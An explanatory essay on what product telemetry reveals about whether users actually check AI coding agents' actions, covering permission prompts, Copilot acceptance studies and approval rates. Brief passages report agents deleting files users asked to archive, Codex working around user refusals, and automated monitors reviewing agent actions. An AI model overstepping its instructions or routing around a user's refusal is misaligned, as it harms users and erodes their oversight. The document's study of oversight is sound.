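# What product data can show about whether users check AI agents' actions

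## What counts as verifying an agent's action, and what does the product record?

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to write and change software by running commands and editing files on the user's computer. A wrong command can destroy work or leak a password, so most of these products ask for the user's consent before some actions. They also keep telemetry, a time-stamped record of events such as a prompt shown, a click or an edit. Companies and researchers use this record to judge whether people supervise their agents. The record shows what users did, but companies and researchers have to infer what users read or understood before acting.

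Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, one folder above the project. Codex writes a short script for the shell (the interface through which a computer takes typed commands) and asks for permission to run it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt. The script tests whether the file exists, stops with an error message if it does not, replaces the word and then searches the file for both words. It is dense with semicolons, brackets and quotation marks. If the user presses "yes" after two seconds, the log contains the prompt, the answer and two timestamps.

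Five separate things may or may not be true of those two seconds:

- The prompt was on the user's screen.
- The user looked at it.
- The user understood what the script would do.
- The user compared that effect with what they wanted, which was one word changed in one file.
- The user was able to refuse.

Verification means reading an agent's action, understanding its effect and comparing that effect with what the user wanted. Users can't verify an action unless the prompt is on screen, and verifying it protects them only if they can refuse the action. Approval is only the click or keystroke that lets the action proceed, however much or little thought the user gave it.

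### How people approve without verifying

Users can approve a permission prompt while barely looking at it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. In the survey, 20.6% of respondents said they approve by default, 33.6% said they skim, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully (people could pick more than one answer). These self-reports are rough, since 70.1% of respondents said on a separate item that they pay close attention to permissions.

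Users can also check only part of a request. In the same survey, 31.8% check the file that the request names and 25.2% concentrate on the command or title. A user who checks only the file in the Codex prompt will see foo, the right file, and may not read the part that changes it.

Understanding fails for a different reason, because a prompt displays a command and the user needs to know its effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py". A programmer can easily see that this runs the Python file setup.py, but the prompt doesn't show what the file contains, and approval covers all of it. Their other example is "cargo build", which compiles a software project. If the project depends on third-party code that an attacker has tampered with, the build can silently read the user's SSH key (a secret file that opens other machines) and alter the shell's configuration. The prompt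 looks the same either way. Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files partly to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. Because they collected only reports of trouble, this figure can't be used to estimate how often ordinary prompts are opaque. But the examples show that users can't verify some actions by reading the prompt, however carefully they read it. They would have to open the script or inspect what it did afterwards.

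A user can understand an action and still not check it against the request. Some of the 290 reports concern agents that deleted files when the user had asked them to archive or rename them. Anyone who works in a shell knows that "rm" deletes, but someone in a hurry, with an agent that has been right all morning, can approve it without asking whether the request called for deletion. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees often approves without much thought because they are "in a rush to deliver something". The Codex prompt makes a similar mistake possible. Next to the plain "yes", it offers a "yes" that also stops future questions about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place. A user who only wanted one word replaced and chooses this option creates an allow-rule, a stored rule that lets all matching future actions proceed without a prompt.

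Users may not be able to refuse effectively even when the prompt offers a "no". One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that looks for an alternative after a refusal has not necessarily bypassed anything. Still, a user who has learned that refusing changes little has less reason to do it. They might read the next request, understand it, dislike it and approve it anyway. In that case the user did check the action, but their approval would wrongly suggest that they were happy with it.

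### Coding agents and code completion

The model in a coding agent acts on the computer through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. A surrounding program, the harness, executes each call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. A permission prompt is the harness's request for the user's consent to one action before it executes the call. A session begins when the user launches the agent in a project folder and gives it a task, and it can include hundreds of tool calls.

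Each session is divided into turns. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops or the user stops it, which counts as an interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. One turn may therefore contain dozens of permission prompts, or none. Anthropic says that Claude Code requires manual approval of each action by default. The comparison of harnesses by Zhong and colleagues is more exact. It reports that the built-in file tools require approval to write within the project folder, but not to read there. Users can also switch to auto-approve, which lets actions proceed without a prompt.

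Code completion is an older and simpler tool than an agent. GitHub Copilot, in its August 2022 version, suggested a continuation in grey text whenever the programmer paused, and pressing Tab inserted it into the file. The programmer could still edit or delete the text before running it, whereas a command approved in Claude Code runs at once, with the user's own privileges on the machine. Accepting a suggestion and approving a command look alike in a log, but putting off checking is less risky with a suggestion. Evidence about completion should therefore be applied to agents with some care. Most of the data on both tools also come from people who write software, so the evidence is even less direct for agents that handle email or bookings for people who don't.

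### What the log holds

The Copilot log is a good model because it is so small. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, write each entry as four items (*t*, *A*, *P*, *S*). Here *t* is the time since the session began and *A* is the action, while *P* and *S* are features of the prompt (the code written so far, which the model continues) and of the suggestion. The action takes one of four values:

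- **shown**: a suggestion appeared on the screen;
- **accepted**: the programmer inserted it;
- **rejected**: the programmer pressed Escape, or typed something that differed from the suggestion;
- **browsed**: the programmer switched to another of at most three suggestions.

A recorded rejection does not show whether the programmer checked the suggestion. A programmer who reads a suggestion, finds a bug in it and types a better line produces the same event as one who never notices the suggestion and keeps typing.

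Each logged event marks a single instant, but checking happens between events. Mozannar and colleagues divide the session into these gaps, which are of two kinds. The first runs from the display of a suggestion to the programmer's response, when the programmer has paused and may be reading the suggestion or planning the next function. The second runs from that response to the next display, when the programmer may be writing new code or reviewing code they just accepted. The log records when each gap starts and ends to a fraction of a second, but not what the programmer does during it.

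Logs from coding agents record more detail, but they also don't show whether the user checked the action. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for exporting telemetry from Claude Code, describes an event for each permission decision. The event contains a timestamp, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. A separate entry records the dwell time, which is how long the agent waited between displaying the prompt and receiving the user's response. Identifiers link these entries to a session and to the user message that started the work. Anthropic lists the same decision fields for Cowork, another of its agent products, so the format isn't limited to programming.

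The source field matters for counting human decisions. The value "config" means that settings or an earlier grant decided the matter and no one answered a prompt at that moment. In an interactive session, "user_temporary" covers both a one-time "yes" and the much larger grant of file access for the rest of the session. If a user dismisses the prompt without answering, that is recorded as a "reject". Before version 2.1.216, some prompts that failed for technical reasons were also recorded as rejects, so older logs may include refusals that no human made.

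The exported record also leaves out most of the action's content, including the text of the command, unless an organisation turns on detailed logging. Without that logging, an analyst of the two-second case would see an acceptance for the shell tool after 2,000 milliseconds but not the script, and could not tell a one-word edit from the deletion of a folder. The product has no event for reading. Anthropic says the product's counter of active time covers typing and reading responses, but defines the user's share of it as keyboard interactions, which don't include reading.

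### When a signal counts as evidence of checking

So the analyst has signals (an approval, a pause, a later edit) and wants to know about something the log does not contain. A signal is evidence of verification only if it is more likely when the user checked than when the user did not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if the user checked ÷ probability of the signal if the user did not check*

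Before seeing the signal, the analyst estimates the odds that the user checked, then multiplies those odds by this ratio once the signal appears. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however common the signal is.

Mozannar and colleagues had programmers label afterwards what they had been doing in each gap. The programmers accepted 80% of the suggestions on screen when the label was "verifying", and 98% when it was "deferring thought", meaning accept now and check later. If those were the only two possibilities, the ratio for an acceptance would be 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82. An analyst who started at even odds that the programmer had checked first would move from 50% to 45% after seeing an acceptance, so acceptance would be weak evidence against prior checking.

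I would not lean on the exact value, and there are two reasons for that in the paper itself.

The definition of "deferring" already includes acceptance, which nearly guarantees the 98% figure. For "verifying", the paper's table gives 80% but its text gives 70%, which would lower the ratio to 0.71.

The choice of comparison matters far more than either flaw. Programmers who were thinking about new code while a suggestion was on screen accepted only 12% of the time, according to the same table. Compared with that group, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.12, or nearly 7, and the analyst who started at even odds would now put the probability of checking at 87%. Pressing Tab can therefore be evidence for or against checking, depending on what the people who did not check were doing instead. To get a usable ratio, the analyst has to average the acceptance rates for all the ways of not checking, weighted by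 how common each one is.

For the user who let Codex run its script, the "yes" has a ratio close to 1, because the script did what the user had asked for and a careful reader would have approved it, as would someone who approves everything. An analyst might learn more from the two seconds, but only with some idea of how fast people answer such a prompt when they have read it and when they have not. The log alone can't provide either figure, because it doesn't record whether the user checked. Researchers have to get them from other sources, such as the programmers' own labels or a test action whose right answer the researchers know in advance.

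## What does accepting a code suggestion say about having checked it?

Acceptance rate is the share of displayed code suggestions that the programmer inserts into the file. GitHub's researchers used it to judge whether Copilot was useful because they had few good alternatives. They could have tested the model on old code by deleting a passage and asking for it back, but a long passage has many correct versions, and nobody has labelled them all. Counting how often people press Tab is much easier. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reported an acceptance rate of 27% for Copilot. An earlier tool, IntelliCode Compose, had reached 10% on the same measure, which its makers called click-through rate.

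Ziegler and colleagues then tested whether acceptance rate was related to productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using Copilot's free preview in their everyday programming, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of telemetry. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Acceptance rate correlated with the average answer at 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. No other single measure correlated more strongly, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in respondents' average answers.

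A programmer can feel productive with a tool without checking its work. Programmers who read every suggestion and like most of them will accept a lot and feel productive, but so will programmers who accept whatever looks plausible and haven't run into the bugs yet. Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often accepted code was still unchanged after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, since a programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion and later deletes it has wasted time twice. Acceptance matched felt productivity better than any of these measures did. Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate for coarse monitoring of a completion system. That modest claim is probably right, but acceptance rate doesn't measure how carefully programmers read the suggestions.

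### Why Ansible Lightspeed's team wanted a "strong" acceptance rate

Ansible is a language for automating computer administration. A programmer writes a series of tasks, each of which names a module (the action to perform, such as changing a router's settings) and sets its options. Ansible Lightspeed, a service from Red Hat and IBM, suggests the code for a task after the user types a description of it and moves to the next line. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) analyses 62,099 suggestions made to the 3,910 people who came back to the service after their first day. These users accepted 40,938 suggestions (65.92%).

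That looks splendid next to Copilot's 27%. But the users went on to delete 7,436 of the suggestions they had accepted, and they rewrote at least half of another 2,713. Sahoo and colleagues therefore proposed a "strong" acceptance rate, which counts a suggestion as accepted only if it meets four conditions:

1. The user accepts it initially.
2. The user does not delete it after accepting it.
3. The user edits less than 50% of it.
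4. The user does not edit its critical components, which for Ansible means the module name.

The fourth condition is there because a task's options depend on its module, so if the module is wrong, the rest is probably wrong too. Under these rules the rate falls to 49.1%, counting 24,811 suggestions that users left untouched and 5,672 that they edited lightly.

Sahoo and colleagues couldn't tell from the telemetry why people deleted so much accepted code. They suggest that users may have found the grey text of an unaccepted suggestion hard to review, so they inserted it, read it properly and then deleted it. That would be deferred verification, which means accepting something with the intention of checking it afterwards. They also suggest that users may have been trying out different descriptions and discarding the answers, which may have involved very little checking.

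The strong rate is a better measure of whether people used the code, but it is a flawed measure of whether they checked it. A user who accepts every suggestion and never looks at any of them again scores 100%. The rate also lowers the score of some users who did look. In 1,710 cases, users changed the module of a suggestion they had accepted, and in 346 of those they only shortened the module's full name to a form they preferred. These users had evidently read the line and seen that the module was right, but the strong rate counts the suggestion as rejected.

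Sahoo and colleagues attribute Lightspeed's higher acceptance rate to a model specialised in one language, which may explain much of the gap with Copilot. But Lightspeed users had just described the task they wanted done, while Copilot offered a continuation whenever a programmer stopped typing, even if the programmer didn't need one. These unwanted suggestions lower Copilot's acceptance rate even if users of both products read suggestions with equal care.

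### Twenty-one programmers label their own sessions

Researchers have to ask programmers what happened before the keypress. Mozannar and colleagues did so with 21 people from their own organisation, including software engineers, researchers and graduate interns. Eleven had never used Copilot and got a short spoken tutorial. Each participant worked on one of eight set tasks, such as writing tests for a function or adding features to an existing class. They had up to 20 minutes and took about 12 on average. The researchers gave the instructions as images so that nobody could paste them into Copilot.

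Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their own screen. A labelling tool had cut the video at every logged event, and it looped each segment until the participant pressed a button to indicate what they had been doing. The buttons covered 12 activities, which Mozannar and colleagues had listed based on their own use of Copilot and revised in pilot sessions. Participants labelled 3,137 segments and pressed "I don't know" for another 353, mostly because the video was unclear. The researchers dropped those 353.

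The table gives the share of suggestions that participants accepted, according to what they were doing while the suggestion was on screen.

| Activity | Accepted | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring thought (accepting now, planning to check later) | 98% | 2 |
| Thinking about or verifying the suggestion | 80% | 2 |
| Writing documentation | 40% | 22 |
| Debugging or testing code | 23% | 7 |
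| Thinking about new code to write | 12% | 4 |
| Crafting a prompt (wording code or a comment to steer Copilot) | 11% | 2 |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 10% | 5 |
| Writing new code | 7% | 2 |
| Editing their own code | 7% | 4 |
| Editing the last suggestion | 3% | 3 |
| Looking up documentation | 0% | 0 |
| Not thinking | no figure | – |

The 70% that the paper's body text gives for verifying is the chance that the programmer accepts a suggestion within the next two logged events. The 80% refers to the suggestion on screen at that moment. The calculations below use the 80% because it is the right figure for working out what we can infer from a keypress.

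The study's totals also give a rough average for the likelihood ratios of pressing Tab, which ranged from about 0.8 to nearly 7. Participants saw 1,024 suggestions and accepted 34.0%, or about 348. They labelled 61 segments as deferring thought, which accounts for about 60 of those acceptances. If the acceptance rate averaged 10% during activities other than verifying and deferring, in line with the better-measured rows of the table, then participants were verifying about 275 suggestions and accepted about 220 (80%) of them. That leaves about 130 acceptances among the 750 suggestions they weren't verifying, or 17%. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.17, a little under 5.

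On this estimate, participants had checked about 63% of the suggestions they accepted, compared with 27% of all the suggestions they saw. Changing the assumed 10% to 7% or 12% moves the 63% to between 58% and 70%. For Copilot in 2022, pressing Tab was decent evidence that a programmer had already done some checking, because ignoring a suggestion took no more effort than continuing to type, which made the grey text go away.

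A permission prompt from an agent is different because the agent waits for an answer. A user who isn't interested still has to respond before the work can continue, and "yes" is the quickest choice. If users who don't check approve nearly everything, the 17% rises to close to 98% and the ratio drops to about 0.8. Accepting a completion can therefore be evidence that a user checked it, while approving an agent's action can be evidence that the same user didn't check.

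### Rejections are mostly people carrying on

Participants rejected about two thirds of the suggestions, many of them with hardly any deliberation. In one of the most common patterns in the recordings, a programmer writing new code passed over a suggestion without verifying it and kept writing. Participants behaved similarly while wording a prompt. They accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions they saw at that stage, although 81.3% of their attempts to steer Copilot this way ended in an acceptance once the wording was right.

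Some rejections did come from checking. One participant wanted the position of the largest value in a table of correlations, excluding the 1s (every feature correlates perfectly with itself, so the diagonal of such a table is all 1s). Copilot suggested a line that returned values instead of positions. The participant rejected it, reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion, which did return positions. But the new comment no longer mentioned excluding the 1s, and the accepted code didn't exclude them. Unless the participant had already removed the diagonal, the code would return only the positions of those 1s. A log would show a rejection followed by an acceptance, which looks like the behavior of a careful user. The participant was probably careful about the error they had just seen, but may have missed the second one.

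Programmers can also read a suggestion, find it useful and still reject it. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds the programmer of a function's name but has the wrong arguments. The paper distinguishes rejections caused by a poor suggestion from those that happen because the user didn't want a suggestion just then. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that users review suggestions strictly.

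### Accepting first and checking later

Deferring the check can be sensible. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a programmer writing a logistic regression, a type of statistical model, while Copilot suggests the code one line at a time. One suggested line calls a function named "cost" that doesn't exist yet, and Copilot suggests the function several lines later. The programmer can't fully check the first line until they see the function, so they accept it and wait. Others accept a suggestion to make it easier to read, because the editor shows suggestions in grey but colours inserted code by its grammar. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that people would be more likely to put off checking longer suggestions, but deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and verified ones 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

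When participants accepted a suggestion but put off checking it, their next activity was verifying in 53.2% of cases. In the other 46.8%, they did something else next, though some may have come back to the code later. If each of the 61 deferrals belongs to a separate suggestion, about one in six acceptances involved a deferral, and about one in twelve involved a deferral with no check immediately after it.

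Measuring time only up to acceptance misses much of this checking. For deferred suggestions, participants spent a mean of 3.25 seconds before accepting. When Mozannar and colleagues included later verification, the mean rose to 15.21 seconds, so nearly four fifths of the time came after acceptance. A few long checks inflate that mean, but the median also rose, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. Even when participants verified a suggestion before accepting it, they looked at it again afterwards 19% of the time, and including that time raised the mean for these suggestions from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. An analyst who measured only the time before acceptance would judge the programmers who deferred checking to be careless, and would be wrong about at least half of them.

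Participants edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted with deferral and 18% of those they had verified first. (The 53.2% above is a separate figure that counts checks, not edits.) An edit after acceptance was thus about three times as likely when the programmer had put off checking, so it is evidence of deferral. The programmer may have made the edit because a later check turned up errors that a quick glance had missed. Or they may have known from the start that the suggestion was rough and accepted it as a starting point, in which case they already understood something about the code when they accepted it. If they never edited a deferred suggestion, they may have checked it and found it fine, or they may have forgotten about it.

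Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferred checking inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting the suggestions that remain in the code after, say, ten minutes. But users can also leave a suggestion unchanged without reading it, as seems to have happened with the Ansible tasks.

### How far to trust the labels

All of this rests on what 21 people reported about their own minds, and the way they reported it shaped the numbers.

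Each segment could carry only one label, and participants were instructed to choose writing if they checked a suggestion and then typed new code in the same segment. Some checks after acceptance were therefore counted as writing, so the 53.2% probably understates immediate checks. Participants labelled each session within minutes of finishing it, which helps with memory, but they were watching the video and knew what they had done next. Someone who saw themselves accept a suggestion and then study it had good reason to label the first segment "deferring".

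More seriously, the list of activities has no label for accepting a suggestion with no intention of ever checking it. "Deferring thought" includes a plan to verify later, and "not thinking" covers people who are ignoring the code or away from the keyboard. Participants could type in their own activity, but they did so only three times, and never for this. Perhaps nobody accepted code this way during a 12-minute task, or nobody wanted to say so on a video call with a researcher from their own organisation. Either way, the study can't show how often people accept suggestions without any checking, which is the behaviour that matters most for supervision.

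The label "thinking about or verifying," by contrast, is too broad, because it covers both a glance at the first line and a careful trace of the logic. The researchers also did not test whether participants understood what they had verified. Eye-tracking studies can at least show where a programmer looked.

The exact percentages could easily differ among people working on their own code under a deadline. The researchers supplied the tasks, so participants would not have had to deal with a missed bug the following week. All the participants came from one organisation, 19 of the 21 wrote in Python, and their individual acceptance rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%. The finding that people often check after accepting still seems solid, since a modest number of clear cases is enough to establish it.

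### Predicting acceptance without the programmer's state of mind

A year later the same group tried to put telemetry to practical use. If a product could predict which suggestions a programmer would reject, it could hide them and save the programmer some reading. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, write the quantity they would like to know as

*P(accept | X, S, φ)*

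which is the probability of acceptance given the code so far (*X*), the suggestion (*S*) and the programmer's state of mind (*φ*). Telemetry contains *X* and *S* but not *φ*, so in practice a model can only estimate *P(accept | X, S)*, an average over whatever the programmer might have been doing at the time.

To see how much this matters, they used the 21 labelled sessions to train two models, one with the activity labels and one without. Each time they trained on 20 programmers and tested on the one left out. The models predicted the programmer's response correctly 61.9% of the time without the labels and 83.6% with them. The first figure is below the roughly 65% that a rule of always predicting rejection would have scored, because these programmers rejected about two thirds of all suggestions. The second figure is probably too high, because the people who assigned the labels already knew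 how each segment ended. Even so, the difference shows that whether someone accepts a suggestion depends heavily on what they were doing when it appeared.

More data helps a little. With nearly 169,000 suggestions from two weeks of everyday work by 535 Microsoft programmers, a model without activity labels reached 81.1% accuracy. Programmers in the test data rejected 77.5% of suggestions, so always predicting rejection would be nearly as accurate. The model was better at ranking. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it would score the accepted one higher about 78% of the time. Mozannar and colleagues also tried to predict how long a programmer would take to respond to a suggestion. Their best attempt explained 13% of the variation, little better than guessing the median every time.

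The proposed filter would raise the acceptance rate without any change in how carefully programmers read suggestions. On the test data, it could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 91.3% of those anyway. Programmers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. Hiding 52.9 would have lost 4.6 acceptances and left 17.9 out of 47.1, which is a rate of 38%, or two thirds higher. (The paper gives 45.6% and calls it a likely overestimate. Its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.) GitHub has since built a minimal version of this filter into Copilot, so a change in Copilot's acceptance rate over the years may reflect the filter as much as the users.

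Acceptance is also a poor target for choosing which suggestions to show. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 short programming problems with known solutions and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose how much of each solution to suggest. When the prompt already included some lines of the solution, a fragment often scored highest. For more than 60 of the problems, the top-scoring suggestion fell within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was the first token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of this bias could come from the model's training data, Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. But a bias toward short suggestions is hard to avoid, because the first line of an answer is more likely to be right than the whole answer. A company that trained its product this way would get a higher acceptance rate, but each acceptance would mean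 less because it would cover less code.

### Why experienced developers accept more from agents

An agent's code usually comes in larger pieces than a completion, and programmers ask for it by describing a task. The best evidence on who accepts it comes from Cursor, a code editor that offers both an agent and a completion feature called Tab. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, analysed how people used Cursor in 2025. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a post on Cursor's own blog, summarises the results. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes the study's design in more detail.

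Sarkar had usage data for 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations and the text of 77,024 messages to the agent. He also compared 24 organisations that already had Cursor when the agent arrived with 8 that didn't, over time. After the agent became the default, the number of code changes that teams merged into their projects rose by 39% in the first group relative to the second. That comparison measured output, while the findings on acceptance are correlations from the usage data.

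More experienced developers accepted more of the Cursor agent's code, the opposite of what Cursor's staff had expected. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) had accept rates about 6% higher relative to the mean, so a rate of 50% would become 53%. The pattern held after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With Tab, less experienced developers accepted more. Among the 21 programmers in the Copilot study, those with less professional experience also accepted more suggestions (37.6%, against 30.0% for the rest), though Mozannar and colleagues warn that the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

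Schulz observes that acceptance depends on how well the agent's output fits what the user wanted and on the user's threshold for applying generated code. A simple model shows why these are hard to pull apart. Let *g* be the share of the agent's edits that are good and *v* the share that the user verifies. Suppose that a user who verifies an edit always judges it correctly, and that a user who doesn't verify it accepts it. Then

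*acceptance rate = 1 − v × (1 − g)*

In an invented example, one user verifies half of the edits (*v* = 0.5), 60% of all edits are good (*g* = 0.6), and the user accepts 80%. A second user accepts 84.8%, which is 6% more in relative terms. Either of two differences would produce this higher rate. The second user may give better instructions, so that about 70% of the edits are good, or the edits may be no better and the user may verify only 38% of them.

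Better instructions are the explanation with the most direct support. For each standard deviation of additional experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to discuss a plan with the agent before asking for code, and users who planned first had higher accept rates. Anthropic's research on coding agents similarly finds that sessions more often end in success, with evidence such as passing tests, when the user knows more about the subject, although intermediate users do almost as well as experts. Schulz suggests a related explanation, that experienced developers may give the agent more clearly bounded tasks. Better instructions and more clearly bounded tasks would both raise *g* without any change in how developers check the code.

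Better judgement means that experienced developers check as much as others but make fewer mistakes when they do. It can raise acceptance because less skilled reviewers sometimes refuse good code that looks unfamiliar. If the first invented user wrongly refused one good edit in five, they would accept 74% of edits overall, and correcting that mistake alone would raise the rate to 80%. But better judgement also means refusing bad edits that others accept, which lowers the rate, so it predicts a rise only if wrongly refusing good edits is the more common error. Schulz's version is that experienced developers are more confident in their ability to evaluate the agent's changes, but we would also expect confidence from people who have stopped looking closely.

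Schulz does not list less checking among the possible explanations, and the Tab result is some evidence against it, since people who had grown careless about generated code should accept more of it everywhere. But a short completion takes a moment to read, while an agent's changes across several files can take much longer, so a busy senior developer might well check the completion and accept the agent's changes without checking them. Another reason for caution is that, in Sarkar's data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. Perhaps they asked for simpler things, but a better ability to judge code is an unlikely explanation.

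Organisations did not reverse significantly more of their merged changes after the agent became the default, which is reassuring about the code as a whole. But that result covers organisations, not individual developers, so it can't show whether the experienced developers who accepted more also let more mistakes through. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which edits were bad before the user saw them. If experienced developers had better judgement, they would accept a smaller share of the bad edits than their colleagues, and if they checked less, they would accept a larger share. If they accepted more only because they wrote better instructions, they would receive fewer bad edits and accept the same share of them.

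## What does a high approval rate say about reading?

Approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users approve. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate for Claude Code at 93%. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Users therefore refused only 3% of prompts, but they rejected 39% of plans, the outlines of intended changes that Claude Code can present before it starts editing.

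Both posts argue for auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier, not the user, decides whether each action may proceed. The August post interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users are "clicking through reflexively" instead of reviewing each command. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That weakens the argument considerably, because someone who reads such a command carefully will approve it too. Anthropic has more direct evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, but the argument from the approval rate has to be judged separately.

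Neither post gives the number of users or prompts behind its figure, or the period it covers. The August post gives dates for some nearby figures, such as June 2026 for its data on settings, but not for the 97%. Neither post breaks the rate down by type of action, so the rates don't distinguish refusing a clumsy edit from refusing a dangerous command.

The posts don't show how refusals are spread across users either. Every user might refuse 3% of prompts, or nine in ten might refuse none while the tenth refuses 30%. Both give the same average if all users see the same number of prompts. In the second case, "reflexive" might be a fair guess about the users who refuse nothing, but it would be wrong about those who refuse 30%.

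### What a 3% refusal rate proves

A version of the model used above for Cursor, which also allows for readers who miss a problem, shows how much the approval rate leaves open. Let *r* be the share of prompts that users read. Let *b* be the share that a careful reader would refuse, because the action is harmful or isn't what the user asked for. Let *d* be the chance that someone who reads such a prompt recognises the problem. Suppose again that users approve every prompt they don't read, and that nothing else causes refusals. Then

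*refusal rate = r × b × d*

A refusal rate of 3% determines the product of the three numbers, but any one of them can be high or low. The table shows how much users would have to read to produce that 3%.

| Prompts a careful reader would refuse (*b*) | Chance that a reader recognises one (*d*) | Prompts users must be reading (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | impossible (300%) |
| 3% | 100% | 100% |
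| 6% | 50% | 100% |
| 6% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 3% |

Users who read every prompt and users who read one in ten can therefore have the same approval rate. Since *b* and *d* can't exceed 1, the product can't exceed *r*, so under these assumptions the 97% approval rate proves only that users read at least 3% of prompts. By the same reasoning, the March figure proves that they read at least 7%.

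Even if an analyst knew that users read 10% of prompts, it would matter which 10%. Suppose that 30 of every 100 prompts deserve refusal and users pick 10 to read at random. On average, they refuse 3 and approve 27 bad actions unread. Now suppose that only 3 in 100 deserve refusal, and users glance at every prompt but read only the 10 that look unusual, which include all 3 bad ones. They again refuse 3, but approve no bad actions. The formula covers both cases if *b* is the share of prompts deserving refusal among those that users read, which is 30% each time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, so some selective reading is likely, but an analyst can't tell from the approval rate how well users select.

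### How many prompts deserve a refusal?

Automated reviewers give a rough idea of *b*. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files a command can change and cuts off the network. Codex asks for approval when an action has to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a separate OpenAI agent that answers these requests in the user's place. In what the researchers call an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7.

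A high approval rate is compatible with reviewing every request. Auto-review assesses every request it receives, so its *r* is 100% by design, and it still approves 99%. On a March 2026 sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%, which suggests that most of the users' approvals were harmless, whether or not anyone had read the requests.

A user might reasonably refuse more actions than Auto-review does. Auto-review is meant to block serious or hard-to-reverse harm, but a user may also object to a pointless command. Auto-review also misses some cases. It refused 90.3% of the synthetic examples in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The right *b* for a demanding Codex user is therefore probably above 1%. The figure doesn't transfer directly to Claude Code, which asks about a different mix of actions.

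Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's classifier show how much *b* depends on the reviewer's standard. The company ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. A fast first stage, tuned to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of them. A slower second stage reasoned about the flagged calls and left 0.4% of all the calls blocked. Anthropic counted even these as mistakes, so it was treating the traffic as essentially harmless.

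If a careful user is as strict as the first stage, *b* is 8.5%, and a 3% refusal rate means that users read at least 35% of prompts. If a careful user is as lenient as Auto-review, *b* is about 1%, so users who read every prompt and recognised every problem would refuse only about 1% of prompts. At least two thirds of actual refusals would then need another explanation.

Readers' chance of recognising an unsafe request depends partly on what the prompt displays. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on requests in which an action that looks permissible is the last step of something forbidden. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 (24.2%) with the most developed experimental prompt. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging the same facts into the researchers'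 preferred design lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included zero.

A company's approval rate could therefore fall after it rewrites its prompts, even if users check no more carefully than before. Users who read every raw command may still miss half of the bad ones, as in the third row of the table. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a shortcut, Ctrl+E, that users can press to get an explanation of a command and its risk before they decide. Pressing it before approving is much better evidence of checking than the approval itself.

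### Refusals that have other causes

Users often refuse a harmless action because they want the agent to do something else. For example, an agent might ask to install a package with one tool when the project uses another. The installation would do no serious harm, but refusing and naming the right tool is the quickest correction. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends refusing with a comment that proposes a safer alternative. It also tells users to ask whether they could get the same information by a method that only reads files, which can lead a careful person to refuse an acceptable command. Anthropic's developer tools support the same use by letting a refusal include a message that redirects the agent.

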